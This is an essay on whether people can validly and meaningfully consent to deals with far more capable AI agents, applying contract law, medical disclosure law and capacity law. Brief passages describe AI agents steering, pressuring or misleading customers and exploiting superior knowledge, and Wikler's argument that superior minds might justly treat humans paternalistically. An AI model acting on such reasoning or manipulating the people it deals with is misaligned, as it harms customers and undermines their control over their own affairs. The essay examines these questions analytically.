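# Can humans give meaningful consent to agreements with far more capable AI agents?

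## What the law asks of consent, and where AI agents enter

Consent is a person's agreement to something that others could not otherwise rightfully do to them or demand of them. Much of private law depends on it. A surgeon who cuts into a patient commits a trespass unless the patient has agreed. An offer to sell a car for $9,000 creates a debt only when the buyer accepts it. Legal philosophers call consent a normative power. Bagchi (2024) explains in *Consent and Disagreement* that people alter their own rights and duties by communicating an intention to alter them.

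A "yes" can also come from someone who is confused, deceived, frightened or dependent on the person asking. Contract law and medical law have long-standing rules for deciding when such a yes does not count. The judges and legislators who made those rules had human beings in mind, whose abilities differ only so much. AI agents (AI systems that pursue a goal over many steps and can act in the world, for example by negotiating, buying or signing) may come to differ far more from the people they deal with. This difference in knowledge, reasoning, speed and persuasive skill is the capability gap. If it grows wide enough, it is unclear whether a human's yes can still serve its legal purpose.

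### Contract looks at the outside, medicine at the decision

In 1952 a Virginia farmer named Zehmer, after some drinks, wrote on the back of a restaurant bill that he and his wife would sell their farm for $50,000. Zehmer later said it had been a joke. The state's highest court enforced the sale anyway, in *Lucy v. Zehmer* (1954), because the buyer had reasonably taken the offer to be serious. Under contract law's objective test, a court asks what a person's words and acts would have conveyed to a reasonable observer, not what he or she privately intended. Neither side can know what the other is thinking, and trade would be difficult if buyers could escape a contract by saying afterwards that they hadn't meant it.

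The results can be harsh. Bagchi describes the case of Christopher Martorella, who agreed in November 2019 to buy a property without making the purchase conditional on financing. The pandemic delayed his mortgage, then his wife was hospitalized with COVID-19, and he could not close on time. Martorella had never thought of his promise as binding whatever happened, but a Massachusetts court held him to it, and he lost a deposit of more than $180,000.

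Once a court finds an apparent agreement, it will release a party only for a recognised defect. The main ones are lack of capacity, misrepresentation, duress, undue influence and unconscionability. Not really understanding what one signed is not, by itself, a recognised defect. The party seeking release normally has to prove that a defect applies.

Medical law starts from the patient's right to decide. In its most quoted statement, from *Schloendorff v. Society of New York Hospital* (1914), Judge Cardozo wrote that adults of sound mind decide what happens to their own bodies, and that a surgeon who operates without their consent commits an assault. According to LSU Law's account of the case, Cardozo meant only bare consent, a simple yes to the operation. The duty to inform came later, and English law treats it separately from consent. A patient who understands in broad terms what the doctor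 proposes to do, and agrees, has given real consent. A doctor who treats a patient without it commits battery, even if the treatment does no harm. If the doctor gets this consent but fails to explain the risks, the consent is still valid, though the doctor may have to pay damages for negligence.

So medicine is a little less demanding about what counts as valid consent than its reputation suggests. It differs from an ordinary bargain in the duty it places on the stronger party. A doctor must help the patient towards an informed decision before touching them, whereas a seller may generally leave the buyer to look after their own interests.

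Bagchi argues that everyday morality falls somewhere between the two, and that the care we expect from people when they consent should rise with the stakes. Agreeing to something that could make you lose your home should take more thought than lending a neighbour a rake. But she also acknowledges that people are careless so often that a high standard would make much less of their consent valid, leaving them less power to arrange their own affairs.

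### Void, voidable, valid and meaningful

A void agreement never binds anyone. A contract to commit a crime is void, as is one with a forged signature. A voidable agreement binds until the wronged party chooses to undo it. If a dealer lies about a car's history, the buyer can cancel and get the money back, or keep the car.

Whether a contract is void or voidable matters most when a third party has since acquired the property. Suppose a swindler tricks an owner into selling a painting and resells it to an honest collector. The owner can usually recover the painting if the first sale was void, but the collector usually keeps it if the sale was voidable and the owner had not cancelled before the resale. The wronged party can also lose the right to cancel by waiting too long, or by carrying on with the deal after learning the truth.

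Misrepresentation, duress and undue influence generally make a contract voidable, so the victim has to notice the problem and act on it. It is often fair to assume that victims can do this when both parties are human. The assumption seems much weaker when one party is far more capable, because people misled by a skilled counterpart may go on believing that they chose well. This concern is an inference from how the remedy works, and no court has stated it.

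Consent is valid when the law treats it as changing rights and duties because no recognised defect undoes it. Meaningful consent expresses the person's own informed and free decision. Consent can be either one without the other. Almost everyone has validly accepted terms of service that they never opened, and the contracts scholar Hoffman writes in *The Decline (and Fall) of Contracts' Empire?* that standard forms have never been so dominant "nor perceived to be less morally legitimate". Conversely, a seventeen-year-old may understand a loan perfectly and want it for good reasons, but in most common-law countries can still get out of it because of age alone.

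### Power, information and persuasion

People can be the weaker side of a bargain in several ways, which are easy to run together because they so often arrive together.

Power is asymmetric when one side can do without the deal and the other cannot. A tenant with nowhere else to live will sign almost any lease. According to Bagchi, consent shows only what someone prefers among the options they had. A woman who rents out her car because she needs the cash prefers the cash to the car this week, but she may still be unhappy with the arrangement.

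An information asymmetry exists when one side knows more about the goods, the market or, increasingly, the other person. Hoffman gives an example from health insurance, citing the law professor Jennifer Oliva. Of the people on US marketplace plans whose insurers denied in-network claims in 2023, fewer than 1% appealed, and AI makes it easy for insurers to predict from past claims who won't. Reading the policy more carefully would not show customers what the insurer has learned about them.

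It also upsets an assumption behind the objective test. Bagchi notes that the person receiving consent usually has little direct knowledge of how well the other understood or deliberated, and that is a large part of why contract law lets them rely on appearances. An AI agent that has talked with someone for weeks may have a good deal of evidence on exactly that question, perhaps more than the person could give about themselves. The excuse for looking only at the outside would then be weaker. (Here too the step from human parties to AI agents is an inference.)

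Someone may have every relevant fact and plenty of alternatives, and still agree because the other side is very persuasive, whether through argument, flattery or good timing.

These problems are worth separating because they need different remedies. Disclosure can narrow a gap in information, but it doesn't help a tenant who has nowhere else to go. More landlords would help that tenant, but would do little for someone whom a skilled persuader could talk into renting from any of them.

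### Whose AI is it?

An AI agent can enter a deal in three arrangements:

- **A firm's AI deals with a person.** The firm uses it to sell, advise, answer complaints or settle claims.
- **A person's own AI deals for them.** Meta's Muse, a personal AI agent, launched in the UK on 24 November 2026, and the CMA (2026), the country's Competition and Markets Authority, confirmed that day that consumer protection law applies to it.
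- **An AI is itself the other party.** No human or company stands behind it to take on the rights and debts.

The last of these currently has no legal basis. Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, argues that AI agents will nonetheless become "consumers of law", using contracts and courts much as people and companies do. Kolt imagines a startup whose founder hands the work to a team of AI agents. One buys market data under a contract, and another negotiates a licence to use someone's intellectual property. If the data never arrives, the agent that paid for it sues for a refund.

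Kolt acknowledges that AI agents lack legal personhood and standing (the right to bring a claim). One workaround he mentions is for the AI agent to enlist a human, and AI agents can already hire people through websites. "Consumer of law" therefore describes how AI agents behave without establishing who owes what. When an AI agent agrees to something today, any resulting debt belongs to a human or a company.

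### Who answers when a firm's AI speaks

The best-known ruling on the point is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022. That day, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It answered that travellers could claim the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even if they had already flown, but it linked to a page that said they could not claim it after flying. Moffatt bought two flights for C$1,630.36 and applied for the reduction within the week, but Air Canada refused it for months.

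Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot had told Moffatt. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called that "a remarkable submission". The chatbot is part of the airline's website, and the airline is responsible for everything on it. Air Canada also argued that Moffatt could have found the correct rule elsewhere on the site. The tribunal saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of a company's website against another. It found that the airline had failed to take reasonable care and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on the chatbot's answer. It ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees.

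A German court has since reasoned in a similar way. *You can't blame the AI* (Heaton, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the Regional Court of Munich held Google directly liable for AI-written search summaries that falsely linked two publishers to scams. Google had argued that users know AI makes mistakes and can check the sources, but the court treated the summaries as Google's own statements.

Regulators take the same view. The CMA's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) says that businesses are as responsible for an AI agent as for an employee, even if another company designed it, and that they can be fined up to 10% of worldwide turnover for breaching consumer law. The guidance is not legally binding, as the law firm RPC's *CMA guidance on complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) notes, but the statutes it is based on are. The CMA's research paper *Agentic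 AI and consumers* (2026) adds that an AI agent that steers, pressures or misleads consumers to their economic harm is likely to be acting unlawfully.

*Moffatt* was decided on negligent misrepresentation, which is a tort, and the contracts for the two flights stayed in place. Air Canada might have had a contractual defence, but it never produced the relevant terms, and nobody asked whether Moffatt's own consent was defective. The ruling supports the idea that a firm must answer for what its AI tells customers, but it does not settle whether a customer can hold the firm to a bargain the AI appears to strike. Gilbert + Tobin, an Australian law firm, recounts how a user got a US car dealer's chatbot to agree to sell a new car for one dollar. Under ordinary contract principles, the buyer probably could not enforce that deal, because nobody could reasonably have believed that the dealer meant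 it.

It is even harder to determine what a firm *knows* through its AI. Gilbert + Tobin describe a Singapore case in which trading programs sold bitcoin at about 250 times the market rate. The platform, Quoine, tried to cancel the trades, arguing that the programs' knowledge of the mistake should count as their users' knowledge. The courts disagreed. Because the programs were deterministic and did only what their programmers had set them to do, the courts looked to the programmer's knowledge instead. That reasoning is hard to apply to an AI agent that learns mid-chat that the customer is grieving or has not slept for two days, because no programmer knew it. This matters because several of the defects that undo a contract depend partly on what the stronger party knew.

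These questions already arise on a large scale. The US insurer Allstate sends customers 50,000 messages a day, and Fortune's *How Allstate's CIO is leaning on gen AI* (2025) reported that generative AI helps remove jargon and make the language more empathetic. According to Hoffman, the company's chief information officer, Zulfi Jeevanjee, went further in speaking to the *Wall Street Journal*, saying that AI writes nearly all of the messages and that staff who handle claims only check them for accuracy. Allstate called the *Journal*'s reporting flawed, according to Tangermann's *Allstate Is Demanding We Delete These Quotes by Its Exec*. But Bloomberg Law's *Allstate CEO Says Bots Write Better Customer Emails Than Humans* (2025) reports that the chief executive had told a Chicago audience much the same thing, and puts the number of staff who used AI for claims emails at 15,000.

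Most such messages do not involve consent. But some contain a settlement offer, and a policyholder who accepts it usually gives up the rest of the claim. An AI-drafted email, written to sound kind, may be the last thing the policyholder reads before agreeing to binding terms.

### The example of Ms A

We can apply each legal doctrine to the same facts by using an invented person, Ms A. She is 70 and owns a house worth $400,000. A finance firm's AI agent has helped her with her household bills for three weeks. It then offers her $40,000 now in exchange for 30% of the house's value when it sells. She accepts in the chat.

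## Capacity: does being far less able than the other side make a person unable to consent?

If Ms A had been nine years old, no court would hold her to her deal. Children generally lack the capacity to make such a contract. Capacity is the ability to understand, weigh and communicate a particular decision, and below that level the law does not treat a person as able to make it. Someone worried about AI agents could build an argument on the comparison:

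1. Children cannot bind themselves by contract to adults, because adults understand so much more than they do.
2. An AI agent may come to exceed an adult's understanding by as much as an adult exceeds a child's.
3. A gap of that size has the same effect whoever stands on either side of it.

So adults could not bind themselves by contract to such an AI agent.

Anyone who accepts all three premises has to accept the conclusion. It is uncomfortable, but adults overrule children's choices every day and think they are right to, so it would look self-serving for them to drop the principle once they are the less capable side.

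The claim about how far ahead AI agents will get is a forecast, and there is no agreed unit for measuring such a lead. A chess program can beat every human and still be unable to read a lease. The relevant skill for a contract is working out where the terms will lead and what the other side will do. But we can grant the forecast, because the argument has more serious problems.

### Why children can get out of their contracts

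In most common-law countries a minor is anyone under 18. A contract with a minor binds the adult, but the minor can usually cancel it before turning 18 or within a reasonable time afterwards. However, minors must pay a reasonable price for necessaries, such as food and lodging, and English law holds them to a job or apprenticeship whose terms benefit them overall. If a court approves the settlement of a child's legal claim, the settlement also binds the child.

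The rule for minors is based on the minor's own age, which legislators use as a rough stand-in for maturity, not on the gap in understanding between the two parties. If two sixteen-year-olds swap a bicycle for a guitar on credit, either can generally get out of the deal, though neither understands much more than the other. An eighteen-year-old who borrows from a bank has to repay the loan, even though the bank knows far more about lending than she does.

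Children become able to make some decisions before others. Bromwich and Millum (2026), in *The Separate Grounds of Competence*, point out that a toddler can own toys but has no power to give them away, whereas a typical eight-year-old can buy a toy or agree to a hug. Scots law similarly lets a child under 16 make contracts of a kind common at that age, provided the terms are not unreasonable. Even if the shopkeeper is very clever, buying a toy is simple enough for an eight-year-old to manage.

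A defender of the argument could reply that the rule exists partly to protect children from adults. This seems right, since children would need much less protection if nobody were any shrewder than a child. But it shows only that a wide gap in ability is a reason to protect the weaker side somehow, not that the weaker side is unable to consent. The law has other ways to protect people who are outmatched.

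### The legal test for adults

The Mental Capacity Act 2005, which applies in England and Wales, presumes that a person has capacity. Before anyone treats a person as unable to decide, they must have taken all practicable steps to help them decide. An unwise decision is not enough to show incapacity.

Under section 3 of the Act, a person is unable to make a decision if they cannot do any one of the following:

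- understand the relevant information
- retain it
- use or weigh it in deciding
- communicate the decision, by any means

A person counts as understanding the relevant information if they can follow an explanation of it in simple language or pictures, and they need to remember it only for a short time. But that information includes the reasonably foreseeable consequences of deciding either way or of not deciding.

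The inability must also come from an impairment of the person's mind or brain. Coventry City Council's *Mental Capacity Act 2005* explains that the Act covers people who cannot make a particular decision at a particular time because illness, disability, drugs or alcohol affect how their mind or brain works. Section 2, as reproduced in vLex's *Mental Capacity Act 2005* (2005), adds that the impairment may be temporary and that a person's age or appearance alone cannot establish incapacity.

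A healthy adult dealing with a brilliant AI agent does not fit this description. The test does not consider the other party's intelligence, and being less able than the agent is not an impairment.

### When the other side cannot tell

The Act mainly governs decisions about the care, treatment and property of people who may lack capacity. For contracts, English courts still use an older test, which the Privy Council applied in a New Zealand appeal, *Hart v O'Connor* (1985). An 83-year-old man of unsound mind had agreed to sell land. The buyer had no reason to suspect this, and the seller's solicitors had proposed the terms. New Zealand's Court of Appeal had undone the sale, but the Privy Council restored it. Under that test, a person who wants to escape a contract must show both that they could not understand its general nature and that the other party knew they were of unsound mind.

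In *Hart v O'Connor*, the seller's side argued that the sale should be set aside anyway because it was unfair. The judges rejected this because an unequal bargain with someone who seems sane is not enough to set a sale aside. A court can step in, however, if the stronger party has victimised the weaker one, and the judges added that victimisation can include "the passive acceptance of a benefit in unconscionable circumstances."

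So contract law considers what the other party knew here, not how clever it was. This could help people who lack capacity. An AI agent that has talked with someone every day for three weeks might notice repeated questions and moments of losing track that a solicitor would miss in a half-hour meeting. The Singapore bitcoin case leaves open whether a court would treat what the agent noticed as the firm's knowledge. If a court did, the firm could not easily claim to be an innocent buyer.

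Indian law's test is more demanding as written. In Legitquest's report of *Kanhaiyalal v. Harsing Laxman Wanjari*, the dispute was over whether a man who was not a "lunatic" might still be incapable of understanding a contract and forming a rational judgement of its effect on his interests. Plenty of healthy adults would struggle to judge rationally how a pension transfer affects them. But the question in the case was still whether the man was incapable "by reason of unsoundness of mind", so the argument from children is no stronger in India than in England.

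### Enough for the task, or enough for the opponent?

Lawyers may disregard the gap in ability only because no human party has ever been far enough ahead for it to matter. This raises the philosophical question of what kind of thing competence is.

On a *threshold* view, people are competent to make a decision if they have enough ability for that decision, and extra ability makes no difference. On a *comparative* view, their competence depends on how their ability compares with someone else's. A driving test uses a threshold, so a learner who drives safely passes and keeps her licence even if other drivers are far more skilled. The argument from children depends on the comparative view, because it treats adults as unable to consent when they are far less able than the other side, however well they understand the agreement.

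The comparative view has consequences that few people would accept. A man could validly buy a kettle from the corner shop, but not the same kettle at the same price from an online store run by an AI agent. He would gain a right to cancel the online purchase, but traders would then have a reason to turn him away, as lenders turn away minors. And if a wide gap in ability were enough to prevent consent, the problem would seem to predate AI, since anyone who buys life insurance deals with a company whose actuaries understand the odds far better than they do.

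Bromwich and Millum give a more basic reason for measuring people against the task. Competence is the ability to do something, and some things are harder than others. A juggler may manage three balls and drop the fourth, and it makes no difference who is watching. (This last step is an extension of their example.)

Bromwich and Millum use the same idea against a well-known proposal by the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, who argued in 1990 that the threshold for competence should rise with the risk to the patient. They imagine a young woman with a mild cognitive impairment who has appendicitis. She understands that surgery will probably save her life, but she cannot follow the case for an extra X-ray, which means weighing a small chance of catching a misdiagnosis against a tiny increase in cancer risk and a co-payment. A test based on risk could find her competent to decide about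 the X-ray but not the surgery. That is the wrong way round, because complexity is what makes a decision hard, and complex decisions are not always the dangerous ones.

The difference between a big decision and a complicated one matters a good deal for agreements with AI agents. Selling a house for a fixed sum is a big decision but not a complicated one. A free trial whose later price depends on forty conditions may be a small decision with terms that hardly anyone can follow.

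### Wikler's question

The philosopher Daniel Wikler raised this difficulty about humans in 1979. He asked why, if people of ordinary intelligence may restrict the choices of people with mild intellectual disabilities for their own good, exceptionally gifted people may not do the same to everyone else. He returned to the question in 2009, imagining a population with minds greatly improved by drugs or genetic changes.

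According to Bostrom and Savulescu's *Human Enhancement Ethics* (2009), Wikler accepted that people differ in mental ability. Egalitarians need only claim that all competent people should have the same civic status, which may still be true. However, societies already bar some adults with serious cognitive impairments from voting, making some financial decisions and even moving about freely. Wikler considered what would follow if the enhanced were as far above ordinary people as ordinary people are above those adults. After comparing the relativistic and threshold views, he tentatively concluded that the enhanced might have a duty, in some circumstances at least, to treat the rest paternalistically.

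The threshold view doesn't rule this out, because the threshold can move. In an extract discussed by readers of the blog Overcoming Bias, Wikler compared life on a farm with life in New York, where intelligence counts for more. Someone who copes well on the farm may struggle in the city without having changed. *The Harms of Enhancement and the Conclusive Reasons View* (Douglas 2015) describes a political version of the argument, adapted from Wikler and Buchanan. Adults run, and believe they have a right to run, democratic institutions that some cognitively disabled adults cannot understand. Far more capable beings might then seem to have a right to set up arrangements too sophisticated for us.

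Buchanan thought in 2009 that being a person is a threshold, and that there is no higher moral status above it. Someone who becomes cleverer or stronger than other people therefore does not gain a higher status. If this is right, a superior mind would not count for more than a human being. But the human being might still be unable to understand a particular decision well enough to consent to it.

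Bognar (2025), in *Liberalism and Human Genetic Enhancement*, also defends equal rights for enhanced and unenhanced citizens, as long as everyone can take part in social and political life. Wikler worries that this condition might not hold. Bognar imagines people who irrationally refuse safe and beneficial enhancements, and argues that officials could not treat them as incompetent for refusing without becoming coercive. By the same reasoning, an AI agent's better judgement about what is good for someone would not show that the person is unable to decide.

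One of the blog's readers objected that adults with disabilities live well in a complicated world with support, and don't want society to undo its progress for their sake. This fits the Mental Capacity Act's principle that people should get help to make a decision before anyone judges them unable to make it. It also suggests that people facing a more complicated world should get better explanations before they lose any rights.

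The Bayesian Investor Blog (2009) finds Wikler complacent about the motives of the superior party who would be in charge, since paternalists have so far been better at serving themselves than the people they control. The objection is even stronger for contracts, because a guardian is at least supposed to act for the other person, whereas a seller wants the buyer's money.

### Simple deals, and deals no human can follow

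For simple deals, the threshold view answers the argument from children. A woman who buys a $30 train ticket from an AI agent understands what she is paying, where the train goes and what happens if she misses it. The agent may be able to do things she could never understand, but they don't change what she needs to understand about the ticket.

A person can still have capacity when they fail to foresee a consequence of an agreement. This matters because the relevant information in the legal test includes "reasonably foreseeable" consequences, and an AI agent may foresee much more than a person can. Suppose a man sells a strip of his garden for $5,000. The buyer's AI agent has worked out from planning records that the strip controls access to a large building site. The man does not know this, but he would understand it at once if someone told him. He has capacity, and his lack of information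 is a separate problem.

Suppose an AI agent offers a homeowner a cheaper mortgage with 4,000 linked clauses. Her payments will depend on interest rates, local house prices, what other borrowers do and contracts the agent has not yet made. Lawyers and economists study the terms for months and still cannot tell her what she is likely to owe.

Complexity alone does not make a person unable to consent. Patients validly agree to general anaesthesia, although researchers still debate exactly how it works, because what they need to understand is what it may do to them. Similarly, if someone could truthfully tell the homeowner that she will never pay more than $1,500 a month and can never lose the house, she could decide on that basis and ignore the clauses. (Whether she should believe the agent if it tells her this is a separate question.) Consent becomes difficult when the consequences cannot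 be described both briefly and truthfully.

In that case, the threshold view no longer supports the deal's validity, because on that view competence means having enough ability for the task, and nobody does. This conclusion is close to that of the argument from children, but it doesn't depend on comparing anyone with the AI agent. The homeowner would be no more competent to consent if a committee of careless humans had written the same 4,000 clauses.

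She would probably still have capacity under the legal tests. She has no impairment, so the Mental Capacity Act does not apply to her difficulty. She also knows that she is mortgaging her house, which is arguably enough to understand the general nature of the contract under *Hart v O'Connor*. No court has considered a case like this, so these are inferences from the existing rules.

Removing the impairment requirement from the law would not help much, because the usual remedy for incapacity is for someone else to decide in the person's best interests. This works for a patient with dementia because a relative or a judge can understand what the patient cannot. Here no relative or judge could understand the deal either, and the only party that might is the AI agent offering it. When only one side can understand the terms, it is better to treat the agreement as defective than to treat the person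 as lacking capacity.

Bromwich and Millum offer a way to do this without insulting the homeowner. They argue that competence combines two rights that require different abilities. The power to consent requires only the capacity to value things, which many people with moderate dementia still have. The right to be free of paternalistic interference also requires the capacity to be responsible for one's decision, including the ability to take on a risk voluntarily. They developed the theory for people with borderline capacity, but it can be extended to healthy adults facing a deal like this one. The homeowner has values, so she can consent. But she cannot responsibly take on a risk that nobody can describe to her, so an outsider who blocked the deal might not wrong her. The theory's support for this last conclusion is less clear, because she is able to be responsible for her decisions in general,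 and some people would say that she is free to gamble.

Ms A's deal is much simpler than that. At today's value the firm's 30% share is worth $120,000, three times the $40,000 she received, and if the house sells for $500,000 it is worth $150,000. Most adults could follow this in a few sentences. Under the English tests, neither her age nor the fact that the deal looks poor shows that she lacks capacity. Unless she has an impairment that stops her from understanding or weighing these figures, she has capacity, however intelligent the AI agent is. If she does have one, *Hart v O'Connor* would still protect a firm that did not know about it, and the argument would then be about what its agent had noticed during three weeks of helping with her bills.

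## Information: what must be disclosed, and what must be understood

The man who sold a strip of his garden for $5,000 had the capacity to sell it, but he didn't know that it controlled access to a building site. The buyer's AI agent had this information, and ordinary contract law would probably allow the buyer not to disclose it. A doctor who withheld something equally important from a patient could be liable for the resulting harm. Neither rule clearly fits an AI agent that both helps people and sells to them.

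### False statements and half-truths

A misrepresentation is a false statement of fact that helps persuade the other side to agree. It makes the contract voidable, and in English law this applies even if the speaker believed the statement.

Half-truths also count as misrepresentations. In *Dimmock v Hallett* (1866), the seller of an estate told bidders that some of its farms had tenants, but not that the tenants had given notice to leave. The court released the buyer from the contract. Opinions usually don't count, since people expect sellers to praise what they sell. But in *Smith v Land and House Property Corporation* (1884), a hotel's owners described its tenant as "most desirable" when he was behind with the rent, and the court released the buyer. The judges reasoned that when one side knows the facts much better than the other and gives an opinion, it implies that it knows facts to support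 that opinion.

By the same reasoning, a firm should have to answer for an AI agent that tells a customer "this plan suits you" when it has evidence that the plan doesn't. The more the agent knows about the customer, the more the remark implies. (The judges had only human sellers in mind, so this is an inference.)

*Culpable Silence* cites three standard textbooks for the general rule in English law that people about to make a contract need not volunteer what they know. The rule applies even to someone who can see the other side making a mistake. In *Statoil v Louis Dreyfus* (2008), two companies were settling a claim over a delayed ship. Statoil's negotiator had the wrong date for the cargo's unloading. His counterpart noticed, discussed it with colleagues and decided not to mention it. The judge upheld the settlement.

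### The tobacco merchant who kept quiet

The classic authority for letting a party to a deal stay silent about what it knows is the US Supreme Court's 1817 decision in *Laidlaw v. Organ*. Early one Sunday in February 1815, a New Orleans merchant named Hector Organ learned privately that American and British negotiators had signed a peace treaty. A wartime naval blockade had severely limited the city's trade (Borden 2008, *Mistake and Disclosure in a Model of Two-Sided Informational Inputs*). Soon after sunrise, Organ called on Francis Girault, with whom he had bargained the evening before over 111 hogsheads of tobacco. Girault asked whether there was any news that might raise the price. Nobody recorded a reply. They closed the deal for about $7,500, the news became public that morning, and the price of tobacco rose by 30 to 50%. Girault's firm then took the tobacco back, and Organ sued.

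The sellers' lawyer argued that staying silent when asked a direct question was as deceptive as lying. Organ's lawyer replied that the sellers were asking for "a romantic equality", since two parties never know exactly the same facts or draw the same inferences from them. Chief Justice Marshall held that Organ had no duty to pass on the news, because such a duty would be hard to keep within limits "where the means of intelligence are equally accessible to both parties." But he added that neither side may say or do anything "tending to impose upon the other", and he sent the case back for a jury to decide whether Organ had done so, which makes the case weaker support for silence than its reputation suggests.

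A capability gap makes Marshall's condition about equal access harder to apply. Either merchant might have heard the news first. The planning records were also open to the man with the garden, but he would have needed to know which of several thousand documents to look for, while an AI agent can read them all overnight. A court could take "equally accessible" to mean that both sides were allowed to look, or that each had a realistic chance of finding the fact. On the second reading, the man has a good argument that access was not equal.

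The legal scholar Kim Lane Scheppele's theory also supports him. She distinguishes shallow secrets, which the other person suspects and can ask about, from deep secrets, which they have no idea exist. Girault faced a shallow secret, because he knew enough to ask. *Uncovering the Secrets of the Common Law* quotes Scheppele's prediction that courts will require disclosure of deep secrets, and of shallow ones if the parties start from such different positions that they don't have an equal chance of finding out. If she is right, most of what a far more capable AI agent knows and a customer doesn't would have to be disclosed.

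### Kronman's case for keeping knowledge private

*Mistake, Disclosure, Information, and the Law of Contracts* (Kronman, 1978) gives the best-known reason for letting people profit from what they know. Its main example is Texas Gulf Sulphur, a mining company that paid for aerial surveys in Ontario and concluded that one tract of farmland probably had minerals beneath it. The company paid $500 for an option to buy the mining rights for $18,000. The copper, silver and zinc turned out to be worth around a billion dollars.

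If the company had been obliged to reveal its findings before buying, the owners would have refused to sell at a farmland price and would have taken the gain from surveys the company had paid for. No one would then survey, and the minerals would stay in the ground. So Kronman argued that the law should treat deliberately acquired information as something like the finder's property. Information that someone picks up by luck does not need this protection, because people will keep coming across it without a reward.

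Borden sets out several replies to the argument. Saul Levmore pointed out in 1982 that a right to silence is useless against an owner who asks the right question, because a buyer who refuses to answer more or less reveals the answer. He concluded that the law should sometimes let such buyers lie. Most people will find that hard to accept, and Borden adds that it would make everyone trust their contracting partners less.

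Another objection is that some information only transfers money from one person to another. The economist Jack Hirshleifer distinguished discovery, which is finding something that might otherwise stay hidden, from foreknowledge, which is knowing early what everyone will soon learn anyway. The ore was a discovery, but Organ's news was foreknowledge, and it is hard to see what society gained from his having it an hour or two before everyone else.

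Kronman's argument for allowing silence is also weaker for sellers than for buyers. Home owners learn that they have termites by living with them, so a duty to tell buyers would not discourage much useful research. US courts often require sellers to reveal such hidden defects. But Borden cites Kimberly Krawiec and Kathryn Zeiler's study of 466 American decisions, which found that none of the theories proposed since Kronman's adequately explained when courts enforce a contract despite one side's silence.

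### When a contracting party must speak

Insurance is the oldest exception. People applying for life insurance know much more about their own health than the insurer does, and the price of the policy depends on their health. Common-law courts have therefore required applicants to volunteer what they know since *Carter v Boehm* (1766). The UK relaxed this duty in 2012 for consumers, who now need only take reasonable care not to misrepresent anything. The duty falls on whoever holds the facts that set the price, so in insurance it has mostly protected large companies from individuals.

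People in a relationship of trust must also disclose what they know about a deal. This applies, for example, to a solicitor who buys property from a client or a trustee who buys from a beneficiary of the trust. German law applies a similar rule more widely. People negotiating a contract must disclose facts that are clearly important to the other side if they know the other side cannot find them out.

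Legislators have added duties for businesses that sell to consumers. The UK's Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, for example, forbids traders to leave out information that the average consumer needs to make an informed decision. But regulators do much of the enforcing, and breaking such a rule does not automatically undo the contract.

### What a doctor must tell a patient

In 1959 a nineteen-year-old typist at the FBI had spinal surgery for back pain. His surgeon had not told him that about one in a hundred such operations leads to paralysis. When his mother asked whether the operation was serious, the surgeon said it was no more serious than any other. The young man fell from his hospital bed the day after surgery, and within hours he was paralysed from the waist down. He still needed crutches nine years later.

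In *Canterbury v. Spence* (1972), a surgeon testified that warning patients of a risk was not good practice because it might put them off surgery they needed. The US Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit rejected this as a general excuse and sent the case back for a jury to decide. Most American courts had judged a doctor's disclosure by what other doctors usually disclosed. The judges objected that this left the decision to the profession when it belonged to the patient. They held that a doctor must reveal a risk if a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably consider it significant in deciding whether to have the treatment.

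The UK took until 2015 to adopt a similar rule. In 1999 Nadine Montgomery, who had diabetes and was just over five feet tall, was expecting a large baby. Diabetic mothers face a 9 to 10% risk that the baby's shoulders will get stuck during birth. Her obstetrician did not mention this, although Montgomery had said more than once that she was worried about the baby's size. The obstetrician thought the risk of serious injury to the baby was very small, and believed that if she told diabetic women about the problem, they would all ask for a caesarean. The baby's shoulders did get stuck, and he was left with cerebral palsy. Montgomery had not asked specifically about this risk, although she was about as well placed to do so as any patient, with a degree in molecular biology and a mother and sister who were both doctors.

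The Scottish courts found for the health board, partly because a responsible body of doctors would also have said nothing. In the UK Supreme Court's *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), the judges reversed this. They held that doctors must take reasonable care to make patients aware of material risks and of reasonable alternatives. A risk is material if either of the following is true:

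- a reasonable person in the patient's position would be likely to attach significance to it
- the doctor knows, or should reasonably know, that this particular patient would be likely to do so

The second part comes from the Australian case *Rogers v Whitaker* (1992). The patient was already blind in one eye, so a risk to the other eye mattered far more to her than it would to most people.

Whether a risk is material depends on how bad the harm would be, what the patient hopes to gain and what else is available, so no percentage separates material risks from immaterial ones. The judges also said that the duty involves a dialogue. A doctor does not fulfil it by "bombarding the patient with technical information" that she cannot be expected to grasp, or by getting her signature on a form.

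The duty to disclose has exceptions for emergencies and for information that would seriously harm the patient's health. The judges kept the second, known as the therapeutic exception, narrow. A doctor can't use it to stop a patient from making a choice the doctor thinks is wrong, which is roughly what Montgomery's obstetrician had done.

Meisel (1977), in *The Expansion of Liability for Medical Accidents*, took a more sceptical view of why courts had widened the duty to disclose. Some treatments go wrong in a fixed share of cases however skilled the doctor is, and patients harmed this way used to get nothing. Meisel argued that judges were using informed consent to compensate them without having to find that anyone had been careless. Under *Canterbury*, though, a patient still has to show that the undisclosed risk came about and that a prudent person would have refused the treatment if told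 of it.

### Who decides which alternatives to mention

A patient needs to know about the alternatives to a treatment as well as its risks, but there may be many alternatives. *McCulloch and others v Forth Valley Health Board* (UK Supreme Court, 2023) concerned a cardiologist who had not suggested anti-inflammatory drugs to a man admitted to hospital with chest pains. He was not in pain when she saw him and had no clear diagnosis of the condition the drugs treat. He died the day after going home. Some doctors would have prescribed the drugs, but a responsible body of medical opinion supported her decision.

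The judges held that the doctor did not have to mention treatments she did not consider reasonable. They imagined a condition with ten possible treatments, of which a doctor, with responsible professional support, thinks four are reasonable. She must explain those four, and the option of no treatment if that is reasonable, but can leave out the other six. The family's lawyers argued that this undermined the patient's right to choose, because patients cannot choose treatments nobody mentions. The judges replied that deciding which treatments are suitable is a matter of medical skill, and that listing every possible treatment could make patients' decisions worse.

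It would be risky to give an AI sales agent the same discretion. A doctor chooses the shortlist for the patient's benefit, and other doctors can judge whether it was reasonable. A sales agent may compare 500 loans and show a customer three. Someone has to shorten the list, but no profession has settled what a reasonable three would be, and the firm may earn more from some of the loans than from others.

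### Why the doctor owes more than the seller

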